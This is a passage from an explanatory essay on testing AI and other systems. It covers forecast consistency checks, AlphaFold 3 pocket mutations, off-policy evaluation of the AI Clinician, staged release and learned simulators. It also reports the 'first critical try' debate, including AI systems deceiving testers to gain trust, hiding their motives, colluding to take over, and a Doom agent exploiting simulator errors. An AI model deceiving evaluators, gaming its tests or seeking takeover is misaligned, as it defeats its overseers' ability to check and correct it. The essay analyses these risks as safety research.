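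Newer models show a similar pattern. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probability that a share's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They measured incoherence by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the answers. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. The gambler buys a bet on each of the two ranges for 0.7833 in total and sells a bet on the combined range for 0.8167. The payouts cancel whatever the share does, so the gambler is sure to gain 0.0334. If each bet is scaled to a third of a unit, so that the stakes add up to one, the profit is 0.0111.

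Ranking the models by this profit gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91. The researchers could also tell 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models apart by this measure of consistency, but only 32 by accuracy. These results come from a single kind of question, however, and some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would distort their accuracy scores.

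Andrews and Sarkar prove that making all the probabilities fit together requires changing at least one of them by at least as much as the profit, and that no larger change is needed. The true probabilities fit together, so at least one of the model's answers must be wrong by at least that much. The average profit against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, was 0.199, so for a typical share at least one of its 14 probabilities was wrong by about 20 percentage points or more. For GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent, this minimum error averaged only 0.2 points, though its real errors may be far larger.

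These checks can be run before the outcomes are known. Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about single days two, five and ten years ahead and found profits of 0.007 to 0.008, compared with 0.002 for the next day. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. Nobody can measure whether the correlation with accuracy holds that far ahead until those outcomes are known.

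### Removing contradictions does not remove errors

Even if inconsistency and inaccuracy go together, making a forecaster more consistent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts until related answers agreed. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably so on other rules, and they did not become reliably more accurate.

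Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, explain why with an example. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40 per cent chance of winning by at least one point and a 50 per cent chance of winning by at least five. Both cannot be right, and the repair that looks fairest is to set both to 45 per cent. This improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50 and 40 per cent, but if they are 40 and 30 per cent, the first forecast was already right and the repair makes it wrong.

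They tested several repairs on a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with web search. Changing the probabilities only as much as needed to remove every contradiction improved the Brier score by just 2.8 per cent. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile the answers also removed every contradiction, but made the score 4 per cent worse. The best method used a smaller model trained to read the forecaster's reasoning for each answer before revising it. This improved the score by 9.3 per cent and reduced the contradictions by 82 to 90 per cent. Without the written reasoning, the improvement in accuracy fell to 2.7 per cent, so most of it came from the evidence behind the answers. The contradictions mainly helped identify which answers to re-examine.

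### Binding sites where nothing should bind

Laws of nature can determine how answers should relate to each other when logic doesn't. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, and programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict where a small molecule will sit. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 places 80.5 per cent of molecules in PoseBusters V2, a standard benchmark, within 2 ångströms (0.2 billionths of a metre) of their measured position. It is less clear whether such programs have learned chemistry or mostly rely on memorised examples of similar proteins. Testing them on new proteins requires determining more structures by experiment.

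Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, avoided most of that work by damaging the pocket. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and they started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They made three altered versions, each replacing all 11 amino acids that touch the ATP: one with glycine, which has almost no side chain to hold the ATP in place; one with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket; and one with amino acids as different as possible from the originals in size and polarity. A program that has learned the physics should move the ATP somewhere else or at least place it differently.

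All four programs tested kept the ATP in its usual position after the glycine change. When phenylalanine filled the pocket, two programs still placed the ATP entirely inside the pocket, and the other two moved it but kept it nearby. Some predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The results were similar for MEK1, a protein that was not in any of the programs' training data, except that one program could not place the molecule correctly even before the changes.

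The researchers then applied the three changes to 285 protein complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. For each change, more than half of the molecules that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position. Its confidence score was little help in spotting these errors, since between 42 and 52 per cent of predictions scoring above 80 out of 100 kept the original position after the damage. Checking all 855 altered complexes in a laboratory would have required making 855 new proteins.

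Masters and colleagues suggest that this happens because these programs look up related proteins in a database before predicting a structure. Changing 11 amino acids in a long chain hardly affects which related proteins come up, so the programs receive almost the same information as before.

This test is more informative than most consistency checks because experiments had already established the original position. If the original and altered predictions agree when they should differ, the altered one must be wrong. This conclusion assumes that the ATP would really leave, so the researchers checked by running detailed physical simulations of the altered CDK2 and estimating how much of the time the ATP stayed bound.

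| Pocket | Share of time bound in simulation |
|---|---|
| Original | 61% |
| Replaced with glycine | 42% |
| Filled with phenylalanine | 0% |
| Replaced with dissimilar amino acids | 0% |

The simulations confirm the failures in the last two rows, but only partly confirm the one in the glycine row. There the ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone, so a program that left it in the pocket may not have been far wrong. In another test, the researchers added small chemical groups to a sugar to stop it from binding. One program, Chai-1, removed the sugar from its pocket after the first group was added, which the researchers describe as the expected response. In their simulation, however, the sugar was still bound 81 per cent of the time after the first group, and only the second drove it out. A tester relying on intuition alone would therefore have marked Chai-1 correct when it was probably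 wrong. The simulations are also approximate, as the 61 per cent for a complex known to bind suggests, and only an experiment could settle the closer cases.

Later work supports this. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* changed up to 70 per cent of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing the replacements that should disrupt the structure most. It reports that the predicted structures stayed the same when physically they should have changed. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* found that a newer program, Boltz-2, identified binding molecules better when they resembled molecules in its training data.

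### Errors that leave no contradiction

A system can be wrong without contradicting itself. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as one where a language model gives the same wrong answer in its most likely response and in all 15 random samples. Repeating the question doesn't expose such an error, and asking a related question may not either. Suppose a model is wrong about 100 facts, and for 80 of them it gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded. Comparing its answers to reworded questions can reveal at most the other 20 errors, even with unlimited queries.

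Consistency has a precise limit as a test of probabilities. By de Finetti's theorem, if no set of bets at the stated probabilities guarantees a profit, some possible set of beliefs explains all the answers. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that a model that passes this test therefore can't fail any other test of coherence on the same answers. Those beliefs can still be absurd. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent, and who is still coherent.

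Developers can also make the checks less useful by training models to pass them. A model that always answers 50 per cent satisfies several of the rules that Paleka and colleagues used, including the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 per cent. Consistency can also depend on how the tester asks. GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost vanished when Andrews and Sarkar asked for all 14 probabilities in one query, while an irrelevant remark such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" increased them. A tester who asks everything at once may miss contradictions that appear when users ask one question at a time.

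A check that finds a contradiction rarely shows which answer is wrong, but it can still save most of the experiments needed to find an error. Suppose 1 per cent of a system's answers are wrong and each takes an experiment to check. A tester who picks answers at random needs 100 experiments on average to find one error. At least one answer in a contradictory pair is wrong, so a tester who checks both will find an error in at most two experiments. The saving applies only to errors that cause contradictions.

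Good relations are hard to find outside tasks with a clear structure. Yuan and colleagues had a language model write related questions for 1,587 forecasts. It wrote an opposite for nearly all of them, but a full set of alternatives, exactly one of which must happen, for only 404. A second model rejected 35 of those sets. A relation can also look sound but be false. A tester might require that a treatment policy never give a sicker patient a milder treatment, but a doctor may be right to spare a very frail patient a harsh drug, and a policy that correctly did the same would fail the check.

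When a task has no single right answer, a tester can sometimes check whether a model's choices are consistent with each other. Andrews describes asking a model to divide a budget between goods at varying prices, then calculating whether any fixed set of preferences could explain all its purchases. GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on such a test, though with only two goods and few budgets there was little opportunity for inconsistency. It is much harder to say how two business plans or two long research reports should relate to each other, and for such work the tester usually still needs a person to read the result or has to wait and see whether it succeeds.

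## Tests that cannot be reset or undone

Testers can reset a simulator to its starting point, but a hospital, a street or a market changes while they wait for an outcome, so they cannot repeat the test under the same conditions.

### What a tester loses without resets

Suppose a delivery robot drives off a kerb. In a simulator, the tester can restore the moment before the fall and rerun the simulation from there 100 times. If the robot falls in 90 of those runs, something about the situation makes it fall, and if it falls in only one, the original fall was mostly bad luck. On a real street, the tester can put the robot back at the kerb but can't recreate the low sun or the passing cyclist. If the robot then stays on the pavement, the tester can't tell whether the fall was a fluke or depended on the cyclist.

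To find the cause of a failure, the tester wants to change one thing and keep everything else the same. In the simulator, the tester can remove the cyclist and run the scene again. A doctor who suspects that a dose was too high can't do the same, because a patient who gets a lower dose the next day is a day further into the illness and may still have some of the first dose in his blood. A randomised trial compares two groups of patients instead. It measures the average effect of a change, but it takes many patients and doesn't show why a particular patient died.

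Near-failures are also less useful when a test can't be reset. Two pilots who nearly collide can report it, but investigators can't return both aircraft to the moment before and try a hundred slightly different turns.

Replay also makes comparisons between systems much more precise. Suppose a company runs the old and new versions of its driving software through the same 10,000 simulated situations. The old version crashes in 100 and the new one in 80, and 75 of those situations are the same. The new version has fixed 25 crashes and introduced 5. If the two versions were equally safe, a split this uneven would occur in only about one comparison in 3,000. If the company instead tested each version on a different 10,000 real journeys, equally safe versions would show a gap as large as 100 to 80 in about one comparison in seven. The company also wouldn't learn which five situations the new version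 had made dangerous.

Even a carefully repeated test may take place under different conditions. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes a medical early-warning algorithm that became significantly less accurate as the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients. People also react to the system under test. If drivers learn that a self-driving car always gives way, some will cut in front of it, so the car will face different traffic than it did in the first month of testing. A doctor who has seen one absurd recommendation will read the next one differently, and the tester can't make the doctor forget the first.

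### Searching for failures by causing them

The expected harm from a series of real tests is

H = n × p × L

where n is the number of tests, p is the chance that a test ends in failure, and L is the average damage per failure. Guided search raises p on purpose. The altered conditions that made a simulated car crash in one run out of eight, instead of one in a million, would do 125,000 times as much expected harm per test on a real road. A thousand ordinary drives would cause 0.001 crashes on average, and a thousand altered ones would cause 125.

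If a tester needs a fixed number of failures, the total harm is about the same whether they come from ordinary runs or from altered tests, in which the tester blinds cameras and sends pedestrians into the road. But if people would have made the ordinary journeys in the same car anyway, measuring them adds no crashes, whereas the tester causes every crash in the altered tests.

Testers can reduce L by using dummies, low speeds or virtual traffic on a closed track. They can also interrupt a test before it ends in failure, as when a safety driver takes the wheel. This prevents the harm, but nobody learns whether the car would have braked in time.

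These precautions depend on knowing roughly how bad a failure could be. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, the first full-scale American test of a thermonuclear bomb, expected an explosion of 6 megatons. They discovered their mistake only when the bomb exploded with a yield of 15 megatons. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that the fallout caused many deaths, though the number is disputed, and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

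In medicine, a guided search would mean choosing the patients a treatment policy is most likely to harm and then treating them as the policy recommends. No responsible hospital would do this, so researchers look for evidence in treatments doctors have already given.

### Estimating a new policy from old decisions

Hospitals keep records of what doctors did and what happened to their patients. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how patients would have fared under a different policy. Many of its methods apply importance sampling to these records, weighting them so that they look as if the new policy had produced them, as *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains. The basic estimate is

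V = (1/n) × Σ wᵢRᵢ

Rᵢ is the outcome of record i, for example 1 if the patient survived and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the product, over all the decisions in the record, of

π(a | s) / b(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy would choose action a for a patient in state s, and b(a | s) is the probability that the doctors would.

Suppose doctors gave drug B to 200 of 1,000 similar patients and drug A to the rest, and a new policy would give everyone drug B. Each record of a patient given drug A gets a weight of 0, and each record of a patient given drug B gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. If 150 of the 200 survived, the estimated survival rate under the new policy is 150 × 5 / 1,000, or 75 per cent.

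This works much less well when treatment involves many decisions. If the policy recommends exactly one action in each state, a single disagreement reduces a record's weight to zero. Suppose the doctors' decision matches the policy half the time at each step. Over 20 steps, one record in 2^20, or about one in a million, matches throughout. A hospital with 100,000 such records would have a 9 per cent chance of finding at least one match, and that record would get a weight of about a million.

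Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This prevents impossible results, such as a survival rate above 100 per cent, but it doesn't add evidence. With one matching record, the estimate is 100 per cent if the patient lived and zero if not. The weights can also differ enormously. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) limits each record's weight to between 10^−30 and 10^10, so one record can still count as much as ten billion records with a weight of 1.

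The calculation also depends on doctors choosing at random among treatments for patients with the same recorded facts. But a doctor may notice something that the record leaves out. If doctors gave drug B mainly to patients who looked stronger, the estimate of 75 per cent is too high. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) points out that a doctor with more information than the AI system will probably get better results, even if the calculation gives the doctor a lower score.

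### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, is a well-known policy learned from such records. It recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but often don't know how much of each a patient needs.

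The program learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the program divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block. It then recommends the doses with the highest estimated value for that state. The researchers defined success as surviving for 90 days, rather than using short-term measures, because treatments that improve blood pressure or oxygen levels can worsen survival.

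In the validation records, fewer patients died when their doctors had given doses close to the program's recommendations. The doctors had never seen those recommendations, and the patients whose treatment happened to match may have been easier to treat. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, a review of such systems, nevertheless took the result as a sign that AI-based dosing far exceeds what a doctor can learn in a lifetime.

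In 2019, Jeter and colleagues criticised the evaluation, reporting that when they repeatedly estimated the value of different policies, a policy of never giving either treatment usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the method discards every patient who received either treatment, so it evaluates this policy only on the healthiest patients. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and untreated, and 196 of them survive. The other 800 are severely ill and treated, and 600 survive. The doctors' survival rate is 79.6 per cent, but the never-treat policy scores 98 per cent, although following it might kill many of the 800.

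Komorowski and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain their program's high score, because on average it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. If it had learned from the same bias, it would mostly recommend no treatment. This is good evidence that the program did not simply learn to withhold drugs, but the score depends on the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations, and they may have been atypical in other ways. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) leaves out this kind of evaluation and cites earlier researchers who argue that even the best methods may fail to tell obviously good sepsis policies from obviously bad ones.

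Komorowski and colleagues also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Jeter and colleagues therefore did not test the AI Clinician, and they left out patients for whom the hardest decision was whether to start a drug.

*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) recounts another criticism, which concerns treatments that doctors rarely give. Suppose 40 per cent of the sickest patients survive whatever the dose. Doctors have given the usual dose a thousand times, so its estimated survival rate is close to 40 per cent. They have also tried ten unusual doses on ten patients each. There is about an 84 per cent chance that at least one unusual dose appears to save 60 per cent or more of its patients, in which case a program that picks the highest estimate will recommend an unusual dose.

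The AI Clinician's developers tried to prevent this by restricting it to doses that doctors gave relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time. The restriction excludes the strangest doses, but a 5 per cent match rate leaves little data for evaluating a long series of decisions. The records averaged 14.4 steps, and even if doctors had agreed with the program half the time, only about one in 22,000 records of that length would match throughout. Fewer than one match would be expected among the 17,083 patients, so the score has to rely on shorter records or partial matches.

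The developers also checked the statistical model that the program had learned from. They used it to simulate 2.5 million patients treated as the doctors would have treated them, and 22.47 per cent died, compared with 22.5 per cent of the real patients. This match shows that the model reproduces average mortality under the doctors' decisions, but it can't confirm what would happen under the program's decisions, because nobody had treated patients that way.

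Later researchers have rebuilt the program. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) reports a similar score on records not used in training, but it used the same kind of estimate and notes that newer sepsis policies still lack reliable benchmarks. The 2021 offline reinforcement learning study found that the recommendations also depend on the definition of success. When the researchers added a reward for short-term improvement, their policy became more like the doctors' and gave less fluid to patients without sepsis. They call the inability to train and test on real patients the main limitation of reinforcement learning in healthcare, since such systems normally correct their errors through further trials.

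### From silent running to full release

The next step after studying old records is silent running, in which a system receives live data and makes recommendations that nobody follows. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes such a study in four intensive-care units in Britain. The researchers aim to confirm that the software works reliably in real time, and they also record the doses that doctors choose.

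Silent running can reveal software crashes, measurements that arrive late or in the wrong units, and doses that any doctor would reject. It can also show that current patients differ from those in the training data. But it can't show what happens when someone follows the advice, and it misses failures that build up over several decisions. Suppose the program would give a patient too little fluid at noon. The doctor gives the right amount, so the program is never tested on the sicker patient its own dose would have produced by four o'clock.

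Testers can then show the advice to people who are free to reject it. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 pilot study* describes a second AI Clinician study, which was designed to ask doctors whether a recommended dose seemed appropriate, whether it would change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. The last question lets the researchers record a potentially dangerous failure without exposing a patient to it. However, the test now relies on a doctor's opinion, which becomes less useful as the program gets better than the doctor.

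*AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the study's registry entry retrieved in June 2026, lists its planned completion date as June 2023 and its status as unknown. Neither study was designed to let the program decide anyone's treatment, so neither could show whether the program saves lives. A randomised trial would need about 4,200 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 22.5 to 20 per cent.

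Live testing is easier when a mistake does less damage. TREWS, a program in the Johns Hopkins hospital system, warns staff that a patient may have sepsis and leaves treatment to them. A false alarm mostly wastes their time, although too many could lead staff to ignore a real one. According to Scientific American, doctors and nurses at five sites used TREWS in more than 760,000 patient encounters over two years. The results suggested earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths. A program that chose doses could not safely start with a trial that large.

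In a reversible pilot, the system acts on its own, but people can undo what it does. A company might, for example, let an agent write emails but hold each one for an hour before sending it. Such a pilot shows what the system does when its actions have consequences, provided that people notice the failure in time and can still undo it. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, gives the example of the Viking 1 Mars lander, whose software engineers could correct by radio. In November 1982 they sent a battery update that accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, and it could receive no further corrections.

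A small pilot can also miss failures that occur only when many people use a system. A navigation program may save time when it sends 100 drivers down a side street but cause a jam when it sends 10,000.

Staged release deals with this by increasing the number of users in steps. The table shows what a company would see at each stage if its product seriously harmed one user in 10,000.

| Users at this stage | Average number harmed | Chance of at least one case | Upper limit on the rate if there are none |
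|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 0.003% |

A company that releases a product in stages, and stops after the first stage in which a failure occurs, would usually harm far fewer people than the 100 it would harm by releasing the product to a million users at once. This works only if the harm appears before the next stage begins. If each stage lasts a month and the harm takes two years to appear, everyone will be using the product before the company records the first case. The company must also survive the first failure and be able to withdraw the product.

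### Failures that permit no second attempt

Some researchers think that a sufficiently capable AI system could cause a failure from which nobody recovers. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) argues that once a misaligned system, one that does not pursue the goals its developers intend, is capable of killing everyone, developers have to succeed at alignment on the "first critical try". Yudkowsky accepts that they can learn from weaker systems first, and that with unlimited retries people would eventually find out what works, but he claims that the tests they can survive will not be enough.

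One reason he gives is that developers have to train and test a system where its failures are safe, but its good behaviour must then carry over to very different conditions where they are not. Developers also can't afford to train a system on the most dangerous tasks, such as by running a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology. A system that can build it must therefore have generalised from easier tasks, and its alignment must generalise just as far. Greater ability also gives a system new options, which may create new failures or bring back ones that developers thought they had fixed.

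Deception matters especially to this argument because a system might behave well during tests to gain its developers' trust. Yudkowsky supposes that deception appears about midway through the sequence of alignment problems in very capable systems. If so, around half of the problems would appear only after systems had begun to deceive their testers.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees that there will be a first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he objects that Yudkowsky often treats this as meaning that nothing can be learned beforehand. He argues that researchers can build small models of alignment failures and improve their methods by trial and error. He also expects developers to keep training systems as they gradually become more capable, so alignment would not have to survive one drastic jump. A system would not need a million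 attempts at nanotechnology either, because it could learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and combine them in a large project.

Christiano thinks researchers can also study deception in advance by deliberately producing it in weaker systems. In his view, the problems that come later hardly matter unless researchers solve deception, because it is enough to cause disaster on its own, and solving it would let them observe and study those later problems. He concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures may not force them to solve it in time.

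*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) distinguishes between whether a critical try exists and how likely it is to fail. Drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try if the water might be poisoned, but this is so unlikely that nobody worries. People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough. One of Carlsmith's central worries is that AI systems may work against attempts to learn about their motives, so that safer tests don't reveal what developers need to know.

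Carlsmith also suggests making some critical tries unnecessary. If no single AI system can take over the world even when it tries, people can survive and study one misaligned system. This would probably require other AI systems to help restrain it, and those systems might then be able to take over by acting together. He thinks this danger would be harder to remove, as would the danger of many systems seeking power at about the same time without a plan.

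Yudkowsky's 2026 essay replies to people who think he rejects experiments. One of its examples is Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe. The engineers had learned from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and understood the relevant physics very well. They lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth had not reproduced those conditions closely enough. Yudkowsky argues that the difference between testing a weak AI system and releasing a superhuman one is much larger than the difference between those tests and the flight, and that AI developers understand their systems far less well than the engineers understood the probe.

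He adds that a test of trustworthiness changes when the stakes rise. Someone who repays a ten-dollar loan may still steal a billion dollars, without having become smarter. An AI system that knows it can't yet take over has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are.

Some commenters on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay accept all this but say the real disagreement is about how much knowledge carries over from weaker systems, which the examples can't settle. One points out that both sides in a war may have only one chance, yet one of them often wins. Another argues that a misaligned system might cheat on its tasks or behave erratically without trying to seize power, in which case developers could survive the failure and try again.

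Researchers could learn a great deal from weaker systems and still not learn enough to make a very capable one safe. Suppose there are 20 kinds of failure that would be fatal in the very capable system, and developers fix every kind that they first see in a weaker one. If each kind has a 90 per cent chance of appearing early, the chance that all 20 do is 12 per cent. If each has a 99 per cent chance, it is 82 per cent. These figures assume that the failures are independent. If many have the same cause, finding one could help developers fix the others, and the chance of fixing all 20 would be higher.

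Yudkowsky's pessimism is right only if at least one fatal kind of failure is likely to escape this process, either because it has no recognisable form in weaker systems or because the repair stops working as systems become more capable. Christiano's more hopeful view requires the serious failures to appear early in some form that researchers can recognise or deliberately produce, even if weak and strong systems don't fail in exactly the same way. It also requires the repairs to keep working through each increase in ability, and developers to be willing to stop and make them.

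The experiments on Go programs give some support to each side. The adversary that found the ring flaw practised against weak versions of KataGo before it beat the strong one, so the weaker versions helped to reveal a serious failure. Repairs were less transferable, since programs trained to resist one form of the attack still lost to others. But KataGo had no incentive to hide its flaws from testers, so these experiments provide little evidence about systems that do.

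## Learned simulators and the limits set by their errors

Testers often use a simulator when a real test is dangerous or impossible to repeat. The results apply to the real world only as far as the simulator resembles it, and that resemblance depends largely on where the simulator's rules come from.

### Three kinds of simulator

A simulator that applies the rules of Go correctly reproduces the game exactly, so every game KataGo lost during the search was a real loss.

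Engineers build other simulators from known physics, writing equations for how a car brakes or a cup slides and setting quantities such as friction to match the real world. These simulators go wrong where a quantity is inaccurate or the equations leave something out, and they take a lot of work to build. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scanned the background of the real workspace, made 3D models of about 120 objects from photographs, and aligned the simulated robot with the real one by hand.

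A learned simulator, or world model, learns its rules from recordings, so nobody has to write down the physics. This appeals to robot engineers because testing real robots is slow (one evaluation of 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work) and conventional simulators model soft objects and visually complex scenes poorly (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *GigaWorld-1*). Some simulators combine physics and learning. Feng and colleagues, for example, modelled the drivers around a self-driving car from recorded traffic.

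### Predicting one step at a time

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a simulator of a scene from the video game Doom, in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They first recorded 10,000 games by a player that moved at random. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. Another took the current numbers, the player's action and a running memory of the game, and learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die.

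After training, the simulator can run without the game. The player chooses an action, the network gives probabilities for what happens next, and the computer draws one possibility and feeds it back in as the new state. The run ends when the network predicts the player's death or after 2,100 steps, about a minute of play.

The judge in this example is part of the learned simulator, so it can be wrong too. Simulators for robots often generate video instead, and a person or another model watches it to decide whether the robot succeeded. In the tests that Ma and colleagues describe, each run starts from the first image of a real trial. The robot's software chooses an action, the simulator generates what the cameras would show next, and the software responds to those images. A complete run consists of 20 to 30 generated segments.

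A learned simulator's errors can build up when it runs alone, because it has to continue from its own predictions. During training, it usually receives the recorded observation at every step, so one bad prediction doesn't spoil the next. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, built learned simulators to search for failures in three programs: one that parks a car, one that keeps a humanoid upright and one that steers by camera. For two of the three, they also trained the simulator to predict several steps ahead without seeing the recorded observations in between.

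### How small errors add up

Suppose that, from any state and after any action, the simulator's probabilities for the next state are within a total variation distance e of the true ones. The simulated and true probabilities of any event at that step then differ by at most e.

Now imagine running the simulator and the real world side by side from the same start, with their chance events linked so that they agree as often as possible. As long as they have agreed so far, they separate at the next step with a probability of at most e. They therefore agree for all H steps of a run with a probability of at least (1 − e)^H. If they never separate, either both runs end in a crash or neither does. The probability of a crash, or of any other event A, can therefore differ by at most the chance that they separate:

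|P_real(A) − P_sim(A)| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H ≤ H × e

With e = 0.0001 and H = 100, the limit is 0.01. A simulator with this limit is accurate enough to distinguish a car that crashes in 20 per cent of runs from one that crashes in 10 per cent, but too inaccurate to measure a failure that occurs once in a million runs. If the simulated crash rate is one in a million, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1 per cent.

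To bring the limit down to one in a million, e would have to be one in 100 million. An error that rare might appear only once in 100 million recorded steps, or a million runs of 100 steps each. Confirming that the simulator is accurate enough would therefore take about as much real experience as waiting for the failure to occur.

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved a related result, the simulation lemma. It limits the error in a system's total reward, adding up the rewards at every step and giving later ones less weight. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, restate it. If the simulator gets the rewards right and each is between 0 and 1, the error is at most

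γe / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the factor by which the weight shrinks at each step. With γ = 0.99, which makes a run count as if it lasted about 100 steps, and e = 0.0001, the total could be wrong by 0.99 out of a possible 100. As *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, this limit grows with the square of the run's effective length. The simulated state can drift further from the true one with every step, and each later reward depends on the drift up to that point.

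### When the bound is too pessimistic

For long runs, H × e is too high. If e = 0.01 and a run lasts 200 steps, it gives 2, although two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The more exact expression, 1 − (1 − e)^H, gives 0.87. Lobel and Parr used this kind of calculation to improve the simulation lemma, and they prove that no further improvement is possible without more information about the errors. In their worst case, the real system stays in a good state forever, while the simulated one leaves it with probability e at each step and never returns.

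Most errors do less damage than that. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that omits the static predicts the images badly but can still predict perfectly whether a robot completes its task. Total variation distance penalizes small errors in exact position especially heavily. If a simulator always places a car one millimetre too far to the left, the distance is 1, the maximum, though the car may behave just as it would in reality.

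Errors in situations the system never meets don't matter either. For example, a simulator for a car that stays on motorways doesn't need to model gravel tracks accurately. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the situations the system meets inside the simulator.

The learned simulators of Xu and colleagues were useful despite large errors. After 30 steps, the predicted states were off by roughly half a standard deviation. For the humanoid and the camera-steered car, this was only slightly better than assuming that every run followed the average recorded path. Yet the simulators were much better than chance at ranking risky starting conditions above safe ones, and simulating the whole run gave better rankings than stopping halfway. A correct ranking is enough for a tester who only wants to know which tests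 to try first, even if the predicted probabilities are wrong.

The bound can also be too optimistic if the tester measures e on the recordings, because they show the results of actions taken at the time, and a new system may choose different ones. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a second version of the lemma with an extra term for this difference.

### Failures that exist only in the simulator

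A false failure appears in the simulator but would not happen in reality. Suppose a simulated car crashes because of a simulator error in one run out of 10,000, while real failures occur in one run out of a million. A million simulated runs will then produce about 100 false failures and one real failure.

This can still be worthwhile. If the tester can recreate each of the 101 crashes safely on a test track, 101 real tests will find a failure that would otherwise take about a million tests to find. But guided search can greatly increase the number of false failures for each real one, because it favours whatever fails most easily. If it makes the simulator's errors 1,000 times as frequent and the real failure only ten times as frequent, that number rises from 100 to 10,000.

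Dann and colleagues explain that a simulator can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still get one crucial step wrong. A program that learns by trial and error can learn to return to that step repeatedly, so an error that rarely occurs in ordinary runs may decide the outcome of almost all the program's runs.

In an early example, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to survive as long as possible in a learned simulator of Doom, and the agent exploited the simulator's errors. In some runs of their first experiments, it moved in a way that stopped the monsters from ever firing. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving, which doesn't work in the real game. The agent also had access to the simulator's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find.

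They then varied the simulator's temperature, which controls how random its predictions are. The table shows the average number of steps the trained agents survived.

| Temperature | In the learned simulator | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

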